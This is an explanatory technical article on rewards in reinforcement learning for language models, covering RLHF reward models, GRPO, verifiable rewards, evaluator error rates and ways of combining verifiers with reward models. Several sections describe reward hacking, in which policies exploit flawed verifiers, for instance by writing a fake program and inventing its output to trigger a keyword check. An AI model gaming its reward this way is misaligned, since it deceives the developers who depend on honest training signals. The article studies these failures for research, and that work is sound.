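# Dense learned rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and what they require of their evaluators

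## From human preferences to pass/fail rewards

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one from that distribution, and appends it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict text from the web and books, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. One way to do this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete responses, each response receives a score, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

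The model under training is the *policy*, and one complete response that it generates during training is a *rollout*. An *evaluator* is whatever turns a rollout into a training signal, such as a second neural network or a program that runs tests. Evaluators differ in how much detail they supply. A *sparse* reward is one number for a whole response, even one tens of thousands of tokens long. A *dense* reward consists of many graded values, in some methods one for every token. Much of the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models uses about the sparsest reward possible, a pass or a fail. Dense learned rewards are meant to provide more training signal from each rollout by using a trained model to supply the detail. Most of the techniques behind them come from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

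### History: learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and people are too slow to supply them all. RLHF began as a way to solve this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, which took hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which behaviour was better, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. This network supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

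OpenAI carried the idea over to general instruction-following in its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps, which became the standard pipeline:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (about 13,000 training prompts).
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.
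3. The policy answered 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

Step 2 needs a rule that connects rankings with numbers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

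P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts who wins. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise, averaged over all the compared pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

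The loss is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred response three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3 if it scores the preferred response three points lower.

This formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth, and recommends testing a reward model on unseen comparisons and downstream results. OpenAI had to set the zero point manually by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model is also fitted to noisy labels, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

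A policy that trains hard against such a stand-in can find responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward overoptimisation. The standard brake is a penalty on moving away from a *reference model*, usually the fine-tuned model from step 1. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i)).

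Suppose the reference model gives two candidate tokens an even chance, and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions match. In RLHF the policy π maximises the average, over its own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where β sets the price of drifting. The average of the logarithm in that expression is the KL divergence between policy and reference.

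The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token. RLHF with PPO therefore already combined a sparse learned score at the end of the response with a dense signal at every token. The dense signal only rewards staying close to the reference, regardless of the response's quality. Later methods replace the reference with a teacher and use the same quantity, the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities on the same token, as a reward in its own right.

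### From a score to an update

Neither a human ranking nor a test suite tells the optimiser which parameters to change. The *policy gradient* gets round this by working on the policy's own probabilities. It makes the tokens of successful rollouts more probable and those of unsuccessful rollouts less probable, in proportion to how good or bad the rollout was:

∇J = average over rollouts of Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

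J is the expected reward. The term ∇ log π(…) is the direction in parameter space that makes token yₜ more probable in its context. Aₜ is the *advantage*, which scales the step in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses the step.

The simplest choice is to set Aₜ to the reward itself. With rewards of 0 and 1, however, the updates are noisy and can only make sampled responses more likely. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward on that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026) restate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

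*DeepSeekMath* (2024) showed that supervised fine-tuning, PPO and several other methods all fit this template. The methods differ in the source of the text, the source of the reward, and the coefficient each token receives. The template also helps explain the newer methods, most of which keep it and change how they compute Aₜ.

Choosing a different Aₜ for each token means working out which tokens made the response succeed or fail, a problem called *credit assignment*. PPO addresses it with a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished response. DeepSeek's researchers objected that a value model is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that long reasoning makes this worse, because the policy may later retract what it wrote, so a partial response is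 a poor guide to the final result. The same paper compares the methods on MATH, a set of competition problems. PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's alternative at the usual default setting but came close to it after careful tuning. The main objections to the value model therefore seem to be the extra computation and the difficulty of training and tuning.

DeepSeek's alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy generates a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

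Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token of rollout i receives that same Aᵢ. The group average does the work of the value model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out the price: trainers often need many more samples per prompt, since a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its peers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. GRPO also limits how much one step can change the policy, as PPO does, and applies the KL penalty directly to the training loss, leaving the reward as it is.

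GRPO does not require a pass/fail reward. *DeepSeekMath* used it with scores from a learned reward model. GRPO suits such models because Bradley–Terry training allows an arbitrary constant to be added to all the scores for a prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes that constant.

### Replacing the reward model with a verifier

Many problems in mathematics and programming have answers that a program, called a *verifier*, can mark as pass or fail. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open family of language models, gave training on these results the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge, from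 RLVR, which trains against a program.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known early case. DeepSeek trained it from a base model using GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, and based the reward on two rules. The accuracy rule compared the final answer with a reference answer in mathematics, or ran the program against test cases in code. The format rule rewarded putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Neither rule checked whether the reasoning was sound. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and each rollout was initially limited to 32,768 tokens. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

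RLVR removes the need to collect human preferences and train a reward model, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes, and this was part of its appeal. The other attraction was that a rule is harder to fool. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the company's previous model, had already described rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* then explained why the company used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks, whether to score whole answers or single steps. Its researchers had observed that in large-scale training such models were open to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the pipeline.

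The paper gives fairly thin evidence for the hacking claim. It documents one case in which the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. It does not include a matched run on mathematics with a learned reward in place of the verifier.

DeepSeek still used learned rewards for part of R1's training. The final model also had to write and converse, and programs cannot check the quality of an essay, so the company trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model, rather than people, chose the better response in each pair. The company trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.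 Verifiers do not cover all of mathematics either. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because their correctness was too difficult to determine.

### Eight rollouts, two passes

Suppose the policy attempts one mathematics problem eight times and the verifier passes two of the attempts. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive values and the six negative ones sum to zero. A variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division and gets +0.75 and −0.25. The same arithmetic for other outcomes gives:

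| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. If one of the two passing attempts spends 700 of its 3,000 tokens on a wrong approach before starting again, those 700 tokens get +1.73 like the rest. If one of the failing attempts is right up to an arithmetic slip in the last line, all its tokens get −0.58, including the correct ones. Training still works because useful steps turn up more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, and the misplaced credit tends to cancel, but this takes many rollouts.

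If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy has then written eight full responses, but the reward contributes nothing to the update, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, has an effect. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for pass/fail rewards, the GRPO update from one prompt equals the average direction of the passing rollouts minus that of the failing ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous.

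If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the G rollouts in a group all pass or all fail with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when p is 1/2, 10% when p is 1/4, and 66% when p is 1/20. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no learning signal. The share in an actual run depends on the data and the policy. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), on training models to assess image quality, reports 3,282 such groups out of 20,832, or 15.75%.

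A common remedy is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full, as *DAPO* (2025) proposed. In the image-quality project, this eliminated wasted groups and improved the results slightly, but it took about 1.87 times as many rollouts and 40% more training time, and the researchers went back to plain GRPO. The number of attempts needed rises steeply for problems the policy almost always or almost never solves. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one pass and one fail takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is 3 for a problem the policy solves half the time and 100 for one it solves 1% of the time.

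Filtering also does little for the problems where the policy has the most to learn. With a fixed group size, hard prompts mostly yield groups in which every attempt fails, so the filter discards them and training concentrates on problems of middling difficulty (*Reinforce-Ada*, 2025). *Reinforce-Ada* samples more attempts for the hard prompts, which helps as long as the policy sometimes succeeds. If it never does, a pass/fail verifier gives nearly correct attempts the same reward as nonsense.

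### Where more detail can come from

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information. For sixteen rollouts of 32,768 tokens each, about half a million tokens in total, the verifier returns at most sixteen bits. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes this bottleneck, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the main limitation of RLVR.

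Programs can sometimes provide more than a pass or fail. A test suite can report the fraction of tests passed, and DeepSeek scored R1's reasoning partly on the share of its words that were in the target language. These graded rewards need no learned judge, but GRPO still spreads each one evenly over the whole response. A programming environment can also return an error message with a line number, which helps locate the fault, but something still has to convert that text into advantages for particular tokens.

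More detailed rewards usually come from a neural network. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue for learned reward models in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* because these models can score intermediate steps and responses to questions that have no reference answer. Other methods take the detail from a stronger model's token probabilities or, in self-distillation, from the policy itself after it has seen the feedback. All of these methods reintroduce an evaluator that learned from data and makes some mistakes, which DeepSeek had kept out of its reasoning training. A developer can keep a check that is hard to fool but cannot distinguish between individual tokens, or use a learned evaluator that can distinguish between them but also trains the policy on its mistakes.

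## How an evaluator's errors affect training

Every learned evaluator makes mistakes, and so do most verifiers. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", and a test suite may pass a program with a bug that the tests don't cover. The number of mistakes is a poor predictor of how much they harm training. Some policies have learned well with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, while others collapsed when trained with verifiers that made very few errors when training began.

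### What RLHF assumes about its reward model

The reward model in RLHF typically learns from responses by an early version of the policy, then has to score later versions that write differently. For this to work well, four things have to be true:

1. The reward model still ranks the policy's responses correctly after training has changed them.
2. The policy cannot learn to produce the responses that the reward model overrates.
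3. The size of a score difference means something, so a lead of three points reflects a bigger improvement than a lead of one.
4. The reward model's errors are independent of the policy's, so it does not approve the very mistakes that the policy tends to make.

Later methods rely on these same assumptions, even when they replace the reward model with a step-by-step scorer or a teacher. The assumption that errors are independent is hardest to justify in self-distillation, because the evaluator and the policy are largely the same network.

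A reward model can misrank the policy's responses even before training has changed the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on comparisons from different sources. One model, trained only on responses from a public dataset, correctly ranked 76.2% of the dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained only on the policy's own responses, correctly ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. The first model would have scored higher on a benchmark built from the public dataset, even though it was worse at judging the policy's responses. Liu and colleagues also find that many reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the responses shifts.

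Errors that the evaluator shares with the model also harm training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. Replacing 10% of the reference answers lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

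### The overoptimisation law

The best-known measurement of what happens when a policy trains too hard against a reward model dates from 2022. Asking people to judge every stage of such an experiment would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for them. Its scores counted as the truth, or "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell, following the curve

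R(d) = d(a − b log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, and setting it to zero gives the peak:

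d_peak = e^(a/b − 1), R_peak = b × d_peak.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4. The gain falls back to zero at d = 7.39, a divergence of 54.6, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of 20.1 and raises the gain there to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower b and almost the same a, so the policy could train for longer before the gain started to fall.

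Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then raises the gold score, on average, by only half as much as the proxy score. This loss is reflected in a, but further optimisation still raises the gold score. The decline must therefore come from another kind of error, which the researchers think is mainly responsible for b. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and patterns that held in that data no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers.

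A KL penalty did not raise the peak in these experiments. It affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. In theory, retraining the reward model on fresh responses works better. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k with unchanged constants, the total gain is b × d × log k higher than in a single run to d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one run to d = 4 gains 1.23, while four rounds of length 1 gain 4 in total. Gao and colleagues derived this from the law but did not test it.

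*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, found that the curve also fits well for methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not be necessary.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approach the question by treating training as a choice among many candidate responses, whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

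σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all candidates that are possible answers to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. A KL budget much above log(pM) therefore buys nothing and risks overoptimisation. Extra data raises the limit slowly: with p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

The experiments tested how peak gold reward depends on data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and the square root of M explained 80.3%. The first two are so close that the exact form is hard to determine. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, which is simpler than training a policy.

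### Random errors shrink the signal

A pass/fail verifier can make two kinds of error. It can pass a wrong response (a false positive) or fail a correct one (a false negative). Let FPR be the share of wrong responses that pass and FNR the share of correct responses that fail. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Then

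- the average reward of a correct response is 1 − FNR
- the average reward of a wrong response is FPR
- the difference between them is J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

If the policy solves the problem with probability p, its average reward is FPR + pJ. Subtracting this baseline leaves an expected advantage of (1 − p)J for correct responses and −pJ for wrong ones. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the expected advantage by J. At J = 0, correct and wrong responses earn the same reward on average, so the reward carries no information about correctness. When J is negative, training favours wrong answers. GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the expected gap between correct and wrong responses becomes J divided by that standard deviation.

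In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) give the figures for several real evaluators. They collected 750 responses from three language models to 250 mathematics problems, most of which they chose because the answers are hard to check automatically. They turned AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, into a pass/fail check by setting a threshold on its score. Recall is the share of correct responses that pass, so J is recall minus the false-positive rate.

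| Evaluator | Recall | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| math_verify, version in the verl training library | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| math_verify, standalone library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| math_reward, a stricter rule in verl | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| general-verifier, a language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
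| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

At threshold 1, the reward model accepts many correct answers that verl's math_verify rejects, but it also accepts nearly half of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.45, compared with 0.68 for verl's math_verify. Raising the threshold makes the reward model accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones, and its J never exceeds 0.51. Its J is still higher than that of the standalone version of math_verify at every threshold.

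These numbers depend on the responses used to test the evaluator. Gupta and Joshi cite another test of AceMath-7B-RM, with artificially corrupted wrong answers, in which it passed only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. That gives a J of 0.59 and the opposite bias. For rule-based checkers, results also depend on small settings. Four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

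In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed how GRPO behaves when the verifier makes random errors. They predicted that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, but takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed the verifier's verdicts at random. Accuracy on new problems rose from 12.8% to 20.8% with a perfect verifier, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0, but fell to 0.2% at J = −0.1. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verdicts would have caught up.

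At J = 0.3, the kind of error affected accuracy, which reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain this. If the policy solves a problem 13% of the time, about 4% of responses pass with only false negatives, compared with 74% with only false positives. The standard deviations are 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Dividing by the smaller number makes the gap between correct and wrong responses more than twice as large.

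The prediction that noise only slows training is weaker when there is a KL penalty. According to Rad and colleagues, noise shrinks the reward, so training settles at a lower accuracy, where the pull towards the reference model balances the reward. Further training does not recover the lost accuracy.

Results from other groups vary a lot between models. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30% (J = 0.4). J gives the expected signal, but some policies evidently tolerate the noise around it much better than others.

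### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Many real errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a particular phrase. J can then be badly misleading, because it averages over the responses the policy writes now, and training changes how often the policy writes each kind of response.

Suppose a policy can answer in two ways. It can work the problem out, which succeeds 30% of the time, or it can use an exploit, a type of answer that is always wrong but that the verifier passes 60% of the time. The verifier passes 95% of correct answers and 2% of other wrong answers. Working the problem out earns an average reward of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.30, and the exploit earns 0.60. If 5% of rollouts use the exploit at first, the verifier's overall false-positive rate is 6% and its J is 0.89, higher than that of any evaluator in the table above.

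A correct answer still earns a higher reward than the exploit, but the policy can produce the exploit every time and a correct answer only when it can solve the problem. Unless the policy quickly gets better at the problems, training shifts it towards the exploit. If the exploit takes over completely, the average reward roughly doubles, true accuracy drops to zero, and the false-positive rate rises to 60%. Trying to solve a problem earns a higher average reward than the exploit only if the policy succeeds more than about 62% of the time, so the incentive to use the exploit is greatest on hard problems.

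In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such failures on purpose by planting errors in an otherwise exact verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format also slowed training, but final accuracy changed little because the policy learned to avoid that format.

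Systematic false positives did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier passed every response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. After writing "Certainly", the policy still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly. It got "python" into its answers by writing a program, and then made up the program's output.

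In another run, the verifier passed answers that were close to the true value. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed. Groups of rollouts then had almost identical rewards, and accuracy stalled.

The error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, a verifier whose errors were distributed unevenly around the true answer caused a collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. The outcome depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much better it scored when it did. The policy did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. Access to an exact verifier helped, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

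Planted keywords are easier to exploit than many natural errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two collections of programming tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a wrong solution. A policy gains little from such errors if each one can be exploited on only one task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with incomplete tests for short Python programs. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

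A useful audit therefore counts the errors and looks for patterns among them. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how to do this for answer checkers without using human judges. The auditor rewrites the reference answer without changing its meaning, and if the checker rejects the new version, that is certainly a false negative. Rewrites that change the meaning expose false positives in the same way, when the checker accepts them. Learned evaluators are harder to audit because many features of a text can affect their judgments. Language-model judges in particular have accepted responses with almost no content.

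### Why an accurate evaluator can teach slowly

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model gives four responses the scores 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but if each response's advantage is its score minus the mean, the largest advantage is 0.0015, so training hardly changes the policy.

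Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on training time that depends on *reward variance*, the variance of the evaluator's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurately the evaluator ranks the responses.

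They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several reward models, and used a strong reward model's scores as the "true" reward. They made one reward model by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but they had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, and training against them raised the true reward faster. In the first couple of epochs, training against one of these imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true scores, whose variance was 0.26.

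Across these runs, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted this early gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The exact figures mean little because there were only a few evaluators, one of them designed to produce slow learning. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may start to fall.

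Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, the best reward model changed from one policy to the next. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance throughout. Training against it raised its scores the most, but the true reward did not rise with them.

These experiments mainly used an algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would turn the four squeezed scores into the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and 3. This restores the size of the update, but it also enlarges differences that are only noise. If four responses are equally good but their scores differ slightly by chance, GRPO still gives the highest-scoring one a large advantage. It therefore discards the overall scale of the score differences within a prompt, although RLHF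 relied on the assumption that this scale is informative.

Even a verifier that never errs produces rewards with low variance on problems the policy almost always fails. On these problems, the policy may learn faster for a while from a less accurate evaluator that gives different scores to different failed attempts.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so the model should have learned nothing from them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math models also improved with rewards for format alone and even with incorrect rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains from random rewards largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025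 problems.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that limits how far one GRPO step can change a token's probability. Random advantages cancel out on average, but clipping does not limit increases and decreases equally. The resulting imbalance favours behaviours the policy already has, which for Qwen2.5-Math include reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are.

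Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

More recent work suggests that the effect extends beyond Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on questions made of random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps, provided that an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the training most likely brought out an ability the models already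 had.

A higher benchmark score after training is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was good. This problem affects most of the literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) ask for four controls: a comparison with a random or empty signal, equal computing budgets, a test on newer benchmarks, and a repeat with a model outside the Qwen family. They also warn about small test sets. AIME has 30 questions, so a single answer moves the score by more than three points, and runs with different random seeds can differ by as much as fifteen points.

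Rad and colleagues ran their coding experiments only on a Qwen model, but they included a random-reward control (J = 0). Accuracy rose by 0.6 points with random rewards and by 8.0 points with a perfect verifier, so most of the 8.0-point improvement depended on the reward.

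## Adding reward-model scores to a pass/fail check

A pass/fail verifier gives no learning signal when every rollout for a prompt gets the same result. A reward model can still rank those rollouts, but it makes errors that the policy can learn to exploit. Several methods therefore combine the two, and the hard part is using the reward model's finer distinctions without overriding the verifier's result.

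### Weighted sums

The simplest combination is a weighted sum, w × verdict + (1 − w) × score, where the verifier's verdict is 0 or 1. Adding the reward model this way brought no clear benefit when Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks was 57.6% with w = 0.1, 58.7% with w = 0.5 and 55.9% with w = 0.9, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are difficult to check automatically, the weighted sums reached 60.2% to 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the verifier alone.

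One likely reason is that reward-model scores have no fixed range, so they can outweigh a verdict worth at most one point. If a correct response scores 3 and a wrong one scores 8, weights of 0.5 each give the correct response 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and the wrong one 0 + 4 = 4. *FLOORA* (2026), on language models for architectural design, describes this problem. When the developers added raw scores to rule-based rewards between 0 and 1, the reward-model score ended at about 29, while the reward for geometric correctness ended at 0.38. Shrinking the scores to a comparable range kept the rule-based rewards high.

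Even after rescaling, a sum still rewards each component separately. Verma trained a search agent on a sum of answer correctness and several terms for good behaviour, such as using the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. The reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. All the terms were rule-based, so this failure can occur without a learned evaluator. Verma argues that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit elsewhere, and instead used *gating*, in which the behaviour terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct.

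### How HERO combines the two signals

Tao and colleagues' own method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), leaves the large differences in reward to the verifier and the small ones to the reward model. The verifier first splits the rollouts for a prompt into passes and fails. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately within each class:

fails: r̂ = −α + 2α × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)

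passes: r̂ = (1 − β) + 2β × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε).

Here s is the response's raw score, s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores in its class, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.05, failing responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing responses receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as α + β is below 1, every passing response receives a higher reward than every failing one, whatever the reward model's scores.

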